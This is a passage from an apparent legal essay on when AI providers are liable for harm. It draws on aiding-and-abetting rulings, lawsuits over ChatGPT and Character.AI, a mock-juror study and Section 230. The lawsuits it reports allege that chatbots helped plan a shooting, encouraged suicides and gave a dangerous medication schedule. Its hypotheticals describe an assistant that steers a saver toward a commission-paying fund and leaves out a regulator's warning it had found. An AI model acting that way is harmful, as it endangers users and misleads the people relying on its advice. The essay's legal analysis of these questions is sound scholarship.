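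The decision groups the limits on helpers' liability into three principles. Liability normally attaches to help with a specific wrong, and anyone alleging help with a whole category of wrongs has to show participation that is correspondingly "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". Failing to act rarely counts as aiding and abetting unless the defendant had a separate duty to act. Routine business that occasionally helps a criminal also rarely counts. Mexico's complaints that the manufacturers did not monitor dealers or make serial numbers harder to remove therefore failed. An AI company could make a similar argument if it were sued for not building a safety filter.

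But a federal statute bars most suits against gun manufacturers over other people's crimes, and Mexico pleaded aiding and abetting to fit an exception. AI companies have no such protection, so someone suing one can still argue that it was negligent even if they fail to prove aiding and abetting.

The strictest of the three decisions concerns copyright. Record labels sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices accusing its customers of sharing music illegally. Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) reports that Cox cut off 32 subscribers for repeated infringement over two years and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the labels $1 billion. In March 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 9–0 for Cox, with seven justices joining the main opinion. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright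 Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that, under the ruling, contributory infringement requires intent, which a copyright owner can prove only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed with the result but would have kept ordinary aiding and abetting as a third route to liability. They would also have let courts infer intent when a defendant acts knowing that harm is substantially certain. Ochoa criticizes the majority for treating a service like a product. The seller of a video recorder never learns what the buyer does with it, whereas an internet provider has a continuing relationship with its customers and can find out which of them are breaking the law. That criticism applies even more strongly to a chatbot, which receives the customer's words. Cotropia and Gibson (*Getting Online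 Copyright Right*, 2026) think the opinion "mangles the ordinary meaning of 'intent'" but defend it on balance because it clarified a confused area of law.

*Cox* does not bind a court hearing a claim for fraud or personal injury, but a provider's lawyers will still cite it. In that case, knowing about particular infringing accounts and continuing to serve them was not enough to establish liability.

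### An answer written for one user

Under *Cox*, a service is "tailored" to infringement only if it has no substantial lawful use, and a general-purpose chatbot has many. Whether the chatbot tailored a particular answer to a particular user's plan is a separate question that arises under *Taamneh*.

There are good reasons to distinguish a chatbot from the platforms in *Taamneh*. The platforms carried posts that the Islamic State had written, whereas a chatbot composes its own answers. For the same reason, it is unclear whether chatbots are covered by Section 230, the federal law protecting websites from liability for what others post. The family in *Taamneh* did not allege that anyone had used the platforms to plan the attack. The Court also noted that the companies had not encouraged, solicited or advised the attack, but giving advice is a large part of what people use chatbots for.

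The provider can reasonably reply that its own conduct was to build a model and release it to the public, probably before this user had typed anything. The model writes an individual answer for everybody, so a user planning a crime got the same service as any other user. On this view, writing an answer is only a more elaborate version of matching a video to a viewer.

That reply is more convincing about the provider's state of mind than about the amount of help. Releasing a general-purpose model shows no wish to assist a particular fraud. But a custom letter that a fraudster can send to his victim helps him much more than a place to post one, even if the service is generally available. Courts weigh help and knowledge together, so a plaintiff should have to prove less knowledge when the model gave a tailored answer. The plaintiff must still prove some, because knowledge is part of the test.

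### Whose knowledge counts

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he plans to cheat his neighbor out of her savings, and it drafts the letters. No employee of the provider reads the conversation. The plan is on the provider's computers in plain English, and the provider's model responds to the details, but it is hard to say that the provider knows about the plan.

Courts usually treat a company as knowing what its employees and other agents learn in the course of their work. Some go further and add up what several employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court approved telling a jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of its employees' knowledge. Even there, a human employee knew each piece. An AI system is not a legal person and so cannot be an agent in this sense. Under the traditional approach, then, nobody at the company knew about the neighbor.

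Singapore's highest court faced a related problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a contract case about trading programs that had exchanged cryptocurrency at roughly 250 times the market rate. The court had to decide whether one side knew that the other was making a mistake, although no human had been involved in the trades. The majority looked to what the programmer knew, from writing the program up to the time of the trades. Those programs were deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output, whereas a language model is much less predictable. The majority's approach would help the provider in the neighbor's case, because its engineers knew only that some users would attempt fraud, and such general knowledge was not enough in *Taamneh* or *Smith & Wesson*.

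A court could instead treat the company as knowing whatever the model processes. If a human assistant had drafted the letters, the employer would probably have been treated as knowing about them, and it seems wrong that a company can avoid knowledge by replacing the assistant with software. But the company would then "know" every plan that anyone typed, including jokes, novels and idle threats. The U.S. Supreme Court also requires conscious participation, and it would be hard to describe the company's participation that way when no person there was aware of the plan.

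If monitoring software flags a conversation and an employee reads it, the company has actual knowledge of it. Knowledge is harder to show if the flag sits in a queue that nobody opens, but the plaintiff could argue willful blindness. According to Ochoa's summary of a 2011 Supreme Court patent case, willful blindness requires that the defendant believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Recklessness is not enough. A company that switched off its alerts because they kept turning up crimes might meet that test, but one that never built any alerts probably would not.

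The knowledge requirement gives companies a bad incentive to avoid reviewing conversations, because what they learn could make them liable. California's ban on blaming harm on an AI's autonomy removes a defense, but the plaintiff must still prove knowledge, so the incentive remains. Negligence handles the problem better because it depends on what a careful company would have found out, so a provider gains less by not looking.

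### Ana's six factors

If Ana's fund is merely expensive, there is no wrong that the provider could have assisted. The same is true when a user harms only himself, or plans a crime in the chat but takes no further step.

A fraudulent fund involves a wrongdoer, but Ana would probably have to sue the provider under state law. In *Central Bank of Denver* (1994), the Supreme Court held that private investors cannot sue for aiding and abetting under the main federal ban on securities fraud. Only the government can bring such claims.

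| Factor | If Ana's fund is a fraud |
|---|---|
| Nature of the wrong | The scheme needs trusting buyers, and the recommendation supplied one |
| Amount of assistance | Large: the assistant picked the fund and filled in the order |
| Presence | The assistant was in use when Ana clicked, but no employee was watching |
| Relation to the wrongdoer | The seller pays the provider 1% of each sale |
| State of mind | Depends on who knew what |
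| Duration | Minutes with Ana, perhaps months of sales for the seller |

Most of the table favors Ana, but she loses if nobody at the provider had any idea that the fund was a fraud. In that case, the provider would not have been aware that it was playing a role in anything illegal, and the six factors cannot make up for that because they only concern how substantial its help was.

Her claim becomes strong if an employee read complaints from cheated investors and the provider kept promoting the fund for its commission. That would resemble *Direct Sales*, which also involved a warning, a financial stake and active selling. The commission is worse for the provider than Cox's flat monthly fee was for Cox, because the provider earns it only when somebody buys the fund.

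Or suppose the assistant searched the web and retrieved a regulator's warning, the most important fact about the fund, but left it out of its answer. No employee saw the warning. Under the traditional approach, the provider therefore didn't know about it, and Ana would do better to sue for careless advice than for aiding and abetting.

### The Florida State University cases

In April 2025, a gunman carried out a mass shooting at Florida State University. Several lawsuits now allege that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, contributed to the attack. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI is liable.

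One plaintiff, a widow, says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. Another, Reese Gourley, who was injured in the shooting, makes a similar claim in a federal suit that names more than a dozen companies affiliated with OpenAI (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). If the plaintiffs can prove that ChatGPT helped him plan it, they will have a direct link between ChatGPT and the attack, of the kind that was missing in *Taamneh*.

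OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the FSU shooting. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the attack. The argument about knowledge would be a defense to a claim of aiding and abetting, and it is also relevant to negligence, which depends on what OpenAI could have foreseen.

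The argument about warning relies on a general rule that people need not protect strangers from a third party. Courts make exceptions for special relationships. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's supreme court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. But a therapist has listened to the patient and formed a judgment, and a plaintiff relying on *Tarasoff* would have to explain who at OpenAI had done the same, which is again the problem of corporate knowledge.

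Florida separately sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026, after widening an investigation of the company to consider criminal charges (WFSU, *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development*, 2026). The suit also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and makes consumer-protection claims. A federal judge has sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). That ruling did not decide whether the claims are true. In late September, Attorney General James Uthmeier asked for a temporary order stopping OpenAI from developing new models until it adds safety measures (Kveglis, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, 2026).

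A criminal case would be harder for the state to win. Florida punishes anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as if that person had committed it, but its standard jury instruction requires a conscious intent that the crime take place. Prosecutors would need evidence that someone at OpenAI wanted the shooting to happen, or a new theory of corporate intent.

Uthmeier has instead proposed a bill that would punish corporations when their chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*, 2026). It would cover companies with "practical control" over a chatbot's design, training, deployment and safety settings (WUWF, *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes*, 2026). Penalties would include large fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of business in the state.

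Control is much easier to prove than knowledge, because a developer obviously controls how it trains its model. If control replaced intent, the state would no longer have to show that any employee knew of a user's plan. It would also punish companies for crimes that nobody there wanted or knew about, which criminal law normally avoids. A fine for failing to take specified precautions would raise fewer objections.

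### The free-speech defense

OpenAI has also invoked the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to punish speech, including through damages awards. The widow has told the court that the amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

The defense has some support in older cases about violent entertainment. After a 14-year-old shot and killed three classmates in Kentucky in 1997, the victims' parents sued the makers of video games and a film he had enjoyed, along with some websites. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), a federal appeals court ruled against the parents, mainly because the companies could not have foreseen the shooting. It added that holding the companies liable for the ideas in their products would raise serious constitutional problems. However, a chatbot responds to one person's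 messages, which may describe a plan, while a game studio addresses the public and cannot hear what a player intends to do.

The First Amendment does not stop the law from punishing people who use words to commit fraud or hire killers. *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) is the closest case to a chatbot that helps with a plan. A contract killer had followed a published murder manual, and the victims' families sued the publisher. A federal appeals court let them proceed with a claim for aiding and abetting, but the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended criminals to use the book. OpenAI has good reason not to make a similar concession, so the free-speech question may also depend on intent.

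Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In a 2025 case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was speech. Even if chatbot output is speech, the First Amendment defense is much weaker in Ana's case, because the First Amendment does not protect fraud and gives advertising for a product less protection than political or artistic speech.

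### Supplying the means of deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, has tried to hold an AI provider liable without proving that it aided a particular wrong. Under an old doctrine, a company that gives others the means to deceive is itself engaging in deception. In 2024, the FTC applied this doctrine to Rytr, a writing assistant with a feature for producing reviews and testimonials. According to the complaint, a user could enter a few words and get a detailed review full of claims the user had never supplied, and some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews.

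Rytr settled and agreed to stop offering any service dedicated to generating reviews. The commissioners had split 3–2. The dissenters objected that the complaint did not show anyone posting a false review, and that the feature could also help customers write honest ones.

The majority had a point that Rytr's software, unlike a word processor, allegedly made up the details that would make a lie convincing. Somebody who generates 10,000 reviews in a month is almost certainly not describing 10,000 purchases, but the dissenters were right that nobody had traced those reviews to a misled customer.

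In December 2025, the FTC set the order aside after a review that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had called for. The commission concluded that the complaint had not met the legal requirements for a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. Control of the FTC had changed since 2024, and Andrew Ferguson, one of the two dissenters, was now its chairman. No court ruled on the theory, and the statute behind it has not changed, so a later commission could use it again.

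## Harm completed by the user's own act

If Ana's fund is merely expensive and not fraudulent, she can't sue the provider for helping a fraudster, so she has to sue it for its own conduct. She could claim negligence, which requires proof that the provider was careless. She could also claim strict product liability, which requires proof that the assistant was a defective product but not that anyone was careless. The provider will answer both claims by saying that Ana bought the fund herself.

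### Where the click enters a negligence claim

Courts rarely impose a duty to protect adults from their own decisions, but they do impose a duty of care on people whose activities put others at risk. A company that recommends investments to savers creates such a risk. Ana's claim is harder because she lost only money, and courts are much warier of such claims, though they readily recognize a duty not to injure people. The main exception in American law covers businesses that carelessly give out false information to guide other people's transactions. It applies only if the customer justifiably relied on the information. Here the click helps Ana, because it is evidence that she relied on the assistant.

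To decide whether the provider breached its duty, a court looks at what the provider did before she clicked. A careful provider may rely on users to do some checking, especially if the order page shows the 5% exit charge next to the button. How much it may rely on them depends on how people actually behave, so research on automation bias is relevant evidence. If the provider's own records show that most customers approve an order within seconds, the provider cannot reasonably treat their approval as a safeguard.

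Ana must then prove that she would not have bought the fund if the provider had been careful. If she clicked without reading the page, the provider can argue that one more line of text would not have changed her decision. She could reply that the warning should have appeared in the conversation, which she did read.

The harm must also be of a kind the provider could have foreseen. Developers cannot predict every answer a model will give, so Yao considers a proposal to ask whether they could have foreseen failures of that general type. Yao thinks this test helps establish a duty but does not settle how to divide fault among several parties. Ana's own act is easier to foresee because the assistant recommended it.

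The provider's last argument is that her click was an intervening act that broke the chain of causation. Two decisions of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, show when a victim's own act does this. In *McKew* (1969), a man's leg sometimes gave way after an injury caused by his employer. He started down a steep staircase with no handrail, without waiting for help, and broke his ankle. The court held that he had acted so unreasonably that the employer was not liable for the second injury. In *Reeves* (2000), police officers knew that a man in custody was at risk of suicide but failed to take proper precautions, and he died by suicide. The court held that his act did not break the chain of causation, because the police had a duty to guard against exactly that act. It halved the damages to reflect his share of the responsibility.

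American courts often ask a similar question, whether the later act was one of the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. But many have traditionally treated suicide as an intervening act unless the defendant had custody of the person or had caused the mental illness behind it. If Ana's provider was careless because it steered her toward a worse fund, her buying that fund was one of the risks that made its conduct careless. Her case looks more like *McKew* if the assistant told her plainly about the cheaper fund and the exit charge and she bought the expensive one anyway.

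### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters, in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after long conversations with one of its chatbots. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), she alleged that the chatbot had encouraged him, and she claimed strict liability and negligence. She also sued Google, alleging that it had supplied the underlying technology.

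The defendants argued that the app was a service, not a product, that they had no special relationship with Sewell that would create a duty, and that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025, the federal judge let most of the claims go ahead.

The judge's reasoning on duty matters for any harm that a user completes. A duty to prevent suicide usually comes from custody of the person, and Garcia conceded that the defendants had no physical custody of her son. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk that they can control. Garcia alleged that the defendants knew the app was dangerous, and the judge held that releasing it under those circumstances was enough to create this duty. On this view, the defendants committed the wrong when they released the app, before the user acted.

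The defendants also challenged the failure-to-warn claim, objecting that Garcia had not alleged any habit of reading software warnings. The judge knew of no authority requiring such an allegation. She found it enough for Garcia to allege that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the risks.

A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the chatbot caused Sewell's death. The question never went to trial. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the suit. The companies also agreed to settle related suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. Fortune (2026) reports that they did not disclose the terms and that the filings contain no admission of liability.

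Goldman predicted in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the 2025 ruling would bring more lawsuits, and more followed. Goldman also warned that early wins might give plaintiffs false hope.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases grouped with it

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. They also allege that it failed to disengage from dangerous conversations and that features designed to keep users engaged conflicted with its safety rules.

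In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It argued that Adam had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The first argument concerns cause in fact. The second is that his own conduct was the real cause, or at least a reason to reduce damages. The third could help or hurt OpenAI. Advice to seek help is a kind of warning, but giving it so often suggests that the system kept detecting the danger while the conversations continued.

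A January 2026 review on Mondaq noted that the court had not resolved duty, defect or causation, and it does not appear to have done so since. In February, the California Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped the Raine case with other suits over ChatGPT. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) puts the number at twelve. Coordination lets one court manage the cases together without deciding who is right. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that lawyers filed four more suits in October and expected them to join the group, so it may still be growing.

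On the same day, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly for claiming that its products were safe. Their examples of harm include dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. These suits may avoid much of the argument over the user's own act, because a state can often prove that a company misled consumers without proving why any one consumer acted.

Another pair of suits deals separately with harm to the user and harm to someone else. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A state case concerns her death, and his estate brought a federal case over his. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause the estate's case, according to the Daily Journal (2026). If both cases reach trial, OpenAI can argue that Soelberg was partly at fault for his own death, but it would be very hard to argue that his mother was partly at fault for hers.

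### Medical advice

Adam Raine's parents have to answer the argument that he misused ChatGPT. That argument is weaker if the user is a patient who wants to get better and follows the advice for its apparent purpose. In 2026, the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death. They allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

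The parents say that ChatGPT was in effect practicing medicine without a license, but unlicensed practice does not by itself prove negligence. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court held that a patient injured by an unlicensed practitioner still had to show that the treatment was careless. The parents' stronger point may be that the alleged schedule was so specific that a patient could follow it without making any further medical judgment. OpenAI could reply that a patient on a prescription drug has a doctor to ask. No court appears to have ruled on the claim yet.

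In another suit, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). The harmful step was inaction, so there was no final click for a confirmation screen to interrupt, and any safeguard had to be in the advice itself.

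### Chatbots as products

American courts have long hesitated to treat advice as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting a reference book, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled for the publisher, holding that product liability does not cover the ideas in a book and that the publisher had no duty to check them. But the court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like instruments. It suggested that software might also be a product if it fails to do what it was designed to do.

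A chatbot is like the book because its output is words, and like the chart because people use it for a particular task. The judge in Garcia's case handled this by treating Character.AI as a product for claims about the app's design, including its lack of age checks and its characters' human mannerisms, but not for claims about ideas or expressions. Ana's lawyer would therefore challenge a design that let a commission influence the assistant's recommendations, rather than what the assistant told her.

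The *Garcia* ruling is one trial judge's decision and does not bind other courts. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to reach a different result in the Florida State University cases, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Plaintiffs can also win without a ruling that the software is a product. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, although the court had declined to extend product liability to their social media platforms (SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*).

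The legal scholar John McGinnis, quoted in JURIST, opposes strict liability for AI because he doubts that courts can weigh all its consequences and fears that it would discourage useful systems. In the classic argument for strict liability, Justice Roger Traynor of California's supreme court wrote in 1944 that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers. Neither argument helps Ana much, because product liability generally covers injuries and property damage, not investment losses.

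The European Union's new Product Liability Directive answers part of the question. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and it applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person does not have to prove carelessness. A court may presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely. When two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover full compensation from any one of them, as Nguyen, Xu and colleagues note in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026).

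The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data files. It does not cover purely financial loss, so if Ana were in Europe, she would need another legal basis for her claim. It also lets courts reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person was partly at fault.

European courts may still have to separate a product from its advice, because the directive's preamble says information is not a product. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the old directive, a newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The EU's top court held that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot that gave the same advice would be software, and therefore a product, but its maker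 could argue that the harm came from the information.

### Autonomy as a defense

California's AB 316, which bans blaming an AI's autonomy, matters little to Ana because her provider can still blame her. It would mainly stop the provider from treating a surprising recommendation as an excuse in itself. The ban has more effect when an agent acts by itself, as in the Davos sponsorship, because the company might otherwise blame the software's independent choice. Yao notes that the law does not say how to divide responsibility between the user and the developer, so a California court would have to do that under the ordinary rules.

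### Dividing Ana's loss

Suppose that Ana learns about the cheaper fund, leaves the expensive one at once and pays the $2,500 exit charge. Suppose also that a court finds the provider negligent, accepts that leaving was reasonable and decides that Ana was partly at fault for not reading the order page. Under pure comparative fault, her damages fall in proportion to her share:

damages = $2,500 × (1 − Ana's share of fault)

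Some states add a 50% bar, under which a victim who bears half or more of the fault gets nothing. Under the older rule of contributory negligence, a victim who bears any fault at all gets nothing.

| Ana's share of fault | Pure comparative fault | 50% bar | Contributory negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2,500 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| 20% | $2,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| 49% | $1,275 | $1,275 | $0 |
| 50% | $1,250 | $0 | $0 |
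| 70% | $750 | $0 | $0 |

California uses pure comparative fault, and Tennessee has a 50% bar. A few states, including Maryland and North Carolina, keep contributory negligence. Under the 50% bar, raising Ana's share of the fault from 49% to 50% costs her $1,275, although no jury can measure fault to the nearest percentage point.

A second rule matters if the seller is also at fault but has no money. Suppose Ana bears 20% of the fault, the provider 30% and the seller 50%. Under proportionate liability, the provider pays only its own share, $750. Under joint and several liability, Ana can collect both the provider's and the seller's shares, $2,000 in total, from the provider.

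### Where mock jurors put the blame

These calculations depend on how juries assign fault, and AI may distort that. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 199 American participants recruited online, who acted as mock jurors. The researchers first taught them to count conduct as legal fault only if it was careless, the harm would not have happened without it, and the harm was foreseeable. Each participant then judged two of four accidents, all costing the victim $100,000:

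- A fan cloned an influencer's voice, and a scammer used a recording to convince her husband that she had been kidnapped.
- A man with a kidney condition ignored a warning on an AI's diet plan and followed a friend's advice to fast as well.
- An editor uploaded a novelist's manuscript to an AI system, which later reproduced parts of it for strangers.
- An AI system deleted a shop's records from a server that the shop shared with a restaurant.

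In the first phase, participants divided fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. In the second, the researchers told them that the AI was not a legal person and could not be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. In the third, participants learned how the law converts percentages of fault into payments, and divided the fault a final time while a calculator showed the amounts.

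Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks for both accidents, 36% assigned the AI some of the fault in at least one. Participants blamed the AI in about 40% of judgments about the manuscript, 37% of those about the deleted records, and only 10% of those about the diet. The amount of blame was at most weakly related to how much participants thought AI systems could plan or feel.

Participants had blamed the AI in 97 judgments. In the second phase, they moved some of its fault to parties other than the company in 71 of these (73%): to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. If they had regarded the AI as the company's responsibility, they would have moved all its fault to the company.

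That figure may overstate the shift, because a participant who scaled up everyone's share to fill the gap would also have moved some fault to the user and the victim. Nguyen and colleagues therefore did a second count of only the shifts that went beyond such scaling. They found these in 26 of 95 judgments (27%), after excluding two in which the AI had received all the fault.

One participant's answers about the manuscript show the larger kind of shift:

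| Party | First phase | Second phase, if scaled up | Second phase, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 10% | 12% | 25% |
| User | 35% | 41% | 45% |
| Company | 40% | 47% | 30% |
| AI system | 15% | – | – |

Removing the AI left the company with less fault than before, although it had built the system and set its defaults.

The user and the victim were different people in all four accidents, but Ana is both. If this participant gave her the combined share of the two, she would bear 70% of the fault and receive $750 under pure comparative fault. If the company had absorbed the AI's 15%, she would bear 45% and receive $1,375. Under a 50% bar, the increase from 45% to 70% would cost her the whole $1,375. A real juror might not add the shares together, but either shift of blame seen in the experiment would hurt Ana.

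The results partially support the moral crumple zone, a concept the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described in 2019. The human who takes the blame protects the automated system and its makers, just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. Her examples include the pilots of Air France Flight 447, who lost control after the autopilot disconnected. Nguyen and colleagues found that blame shifted to nearby humans, but in most cases by no more than scaling would explain. Some of it also shifted to victims who had never operated the AI. The study had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without being told to exclude the AI, so some of the changes may just reflect second thoughts.

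Earlier experiments have had mixed results. Among those that Nguyen and colleagues review, Awad and colleagues found that people blamed an automated driver less than a human one when both made mistakes, while Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more. Lima and colleagues found that people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more. That last result is better for Ana, although it concerns payment rather than fault.

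An experiment about doctors comes closer to her situation because a human acted on an AI's advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, people judged the doctor more favorably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice gained no similar advantage. Following an AI can therefore look reasonable to a jury, especially when the advice is conventional. But the participants were judging a professional who had harmed someone else, and they might judge a saver who had harmed herself more or less harshly.

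In the third phase of the mock-juror experiment, few people adjusted their findings to avoid a harsh legal cutoff. Among people who had learned about a cutoff, 10 of 258 judgments crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 among people who had not. None of the four cutoff rules had a statistically significant effect by itself, although together they moved results in the victim's favor by 3.9 percentage points. One participant lowered a victim's share of the fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to restore compensation, and gave almost the same explanation as before. Best and Donohue's study of real verdicts suggests a stronger effect, because juries in states with a cutoff were less likely to put more than half of the fault on the victim. Real jurors deliberate and hear lawyers argue, which may help explain the difference, but the states may also differ in other ways.

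Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable. A victim could then collect from the company even if the jury had shifted blame to a user with no money. The researchers acknowledge that this would not help when the jury shifts blame to the victim. Ana is both the user and the victim, so any fault a jury shifted to her would still reduce her compensation.

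## Platforms and marketplaces

Even if a jury assigned no fault to Ana, the provider could argue that it was only an intermediary, meaning a business that connects parties or carries their content or transactions without being a party itself. Whether that argument works depends on what the assistant did to the seller's words or to the sale.

### Whose information it is

In the United States, an intermediary's main defense to claims about content is Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996. Under its core sentence, quoted in full by Reason, the defense applies if the defendant runs an online service, the claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some information, and "another information content provider" provided that information.

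The third condition is the difficult one for AI. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Two parties can therefore both be content providers for the same text, and a company that helped create it loses the defense.

*Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* is the leading decision on partial responsibility. It comes from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, and Chief Judge Kozinski (2008) wrote the majority opinion. Roommates.com matched people who had spare rooms with people who wanted one. Before they could use the site, users had to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and pick their roommate preferences from drop-down menus. Two fair-housing groups sued, alleging illegal discrimination.

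The court considered the site's functions separately. It denied immunity for the questions, because the company had written them, and for the resulting profiles, because the company had required the answers and supplied the options. It also denied immunity for the search and email systems, which used those answers to steer people away from some listings. According to WILMap, Stanford's database of intermediary law, the company kept its immunity for what users wrote in the free-text boxes.

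Under the court's "material contribution" test, a website loses immunity for content if it contributes materially to what makes that content allegedly unlawful. In the opinion's examples, a site that corrects the spelling in a user's message keeps its immunity, but a site that deletes "not" from "he did not steal the artwork" loses it.

Roommates.com also argued, as Ana's provider might, that each profile was the user's doing because the user took the last step before it appeared. Kozinski doubted that the user did take the last step, and did not see why it mattered. A cinema's projectionist "may push the last button before a film is displayed", he wrote, but is not the movie's sole producer. This reasoning is about who created content, not who caused a loss, so it does not decide whether Ana's click broke the chain of causation. It does suggest that her click could not give the provider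 immunity for a recommendation that its own assistant wrote.

### Text that an AI writes

Section 230 fits chatbot answers badly because often no other person provided them. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law as a congressman, believes that a service that helped create the content has no immunity, according to Reason. OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate hearing in 2023, "I don't think Section 230 is even the right framework," Semafor reports. Semafor also reports that Character.AI tried a Section 230 defense in the *Garcia* case, but a commentator quoted by Fortune (2025) says it did not. The judge did not rule on Section 230.

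The best argument for immunity is that a model recombines other people's writing in response to a user's prompt. That argument is persuasive when an assistant quotes a page word for word. Suppose the seller's website falsely claims that Ana's fund has never lost money. An assistant that displays that sentence is passing on the seller's information. If it adds that the fund is a safe choice for her retirement, it has provided something new. A close paraphrase is harder to classify. The assistant chose the words, but the *Roommates.com* test depends on who contributed to the false claim, which came from the seller.

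A federal judge in California drew a similar distinction in two cases on March 24, 2026. Both concerned Facebook and Instagram ads for Chinese penny stocks, whose promoters pushed up the price and then sold. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads. The judge called this "nothing more than an averment of facilitation" and dismissed the case (Goldman, 2026, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*). In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's advertising tool had also generated some of the false text and images. The judge let that case proceed, reasoning that the scammers had supplied the inspiration but the language was "still the creation of Meta". The judge considered these allegations stronger than those in an earlier case, in which Meta had allegedly only optimized how an ad looked (The Volokh Conspiracy,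 2026).

Meta also argued that software had reviewed the ads with no human involved. The judge found this "confounding" and refused to let Meta claim ignorance on the ground that a program had done the first check. This reasoning would help anyone who has to prove what an AI provider knew, but Goldman criticizes the judge for giving only superficial treatment to the question of when a company knows what its machines have processed.

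The *Bouck* plaintiffs lost less than three months later. A federal statute bars most class actions under state law over false statements that led people to buy traded securities. The statute barred the suit if Meta's words had persuaded the plaintiffs to buy, and otherwise those words had not caused their loss. Another judge applied the same reasoning to two similar cases in July. Ana might avoid this problem by suing alone, because the statute targets group suits, generally those on behalf of more than 50 people.

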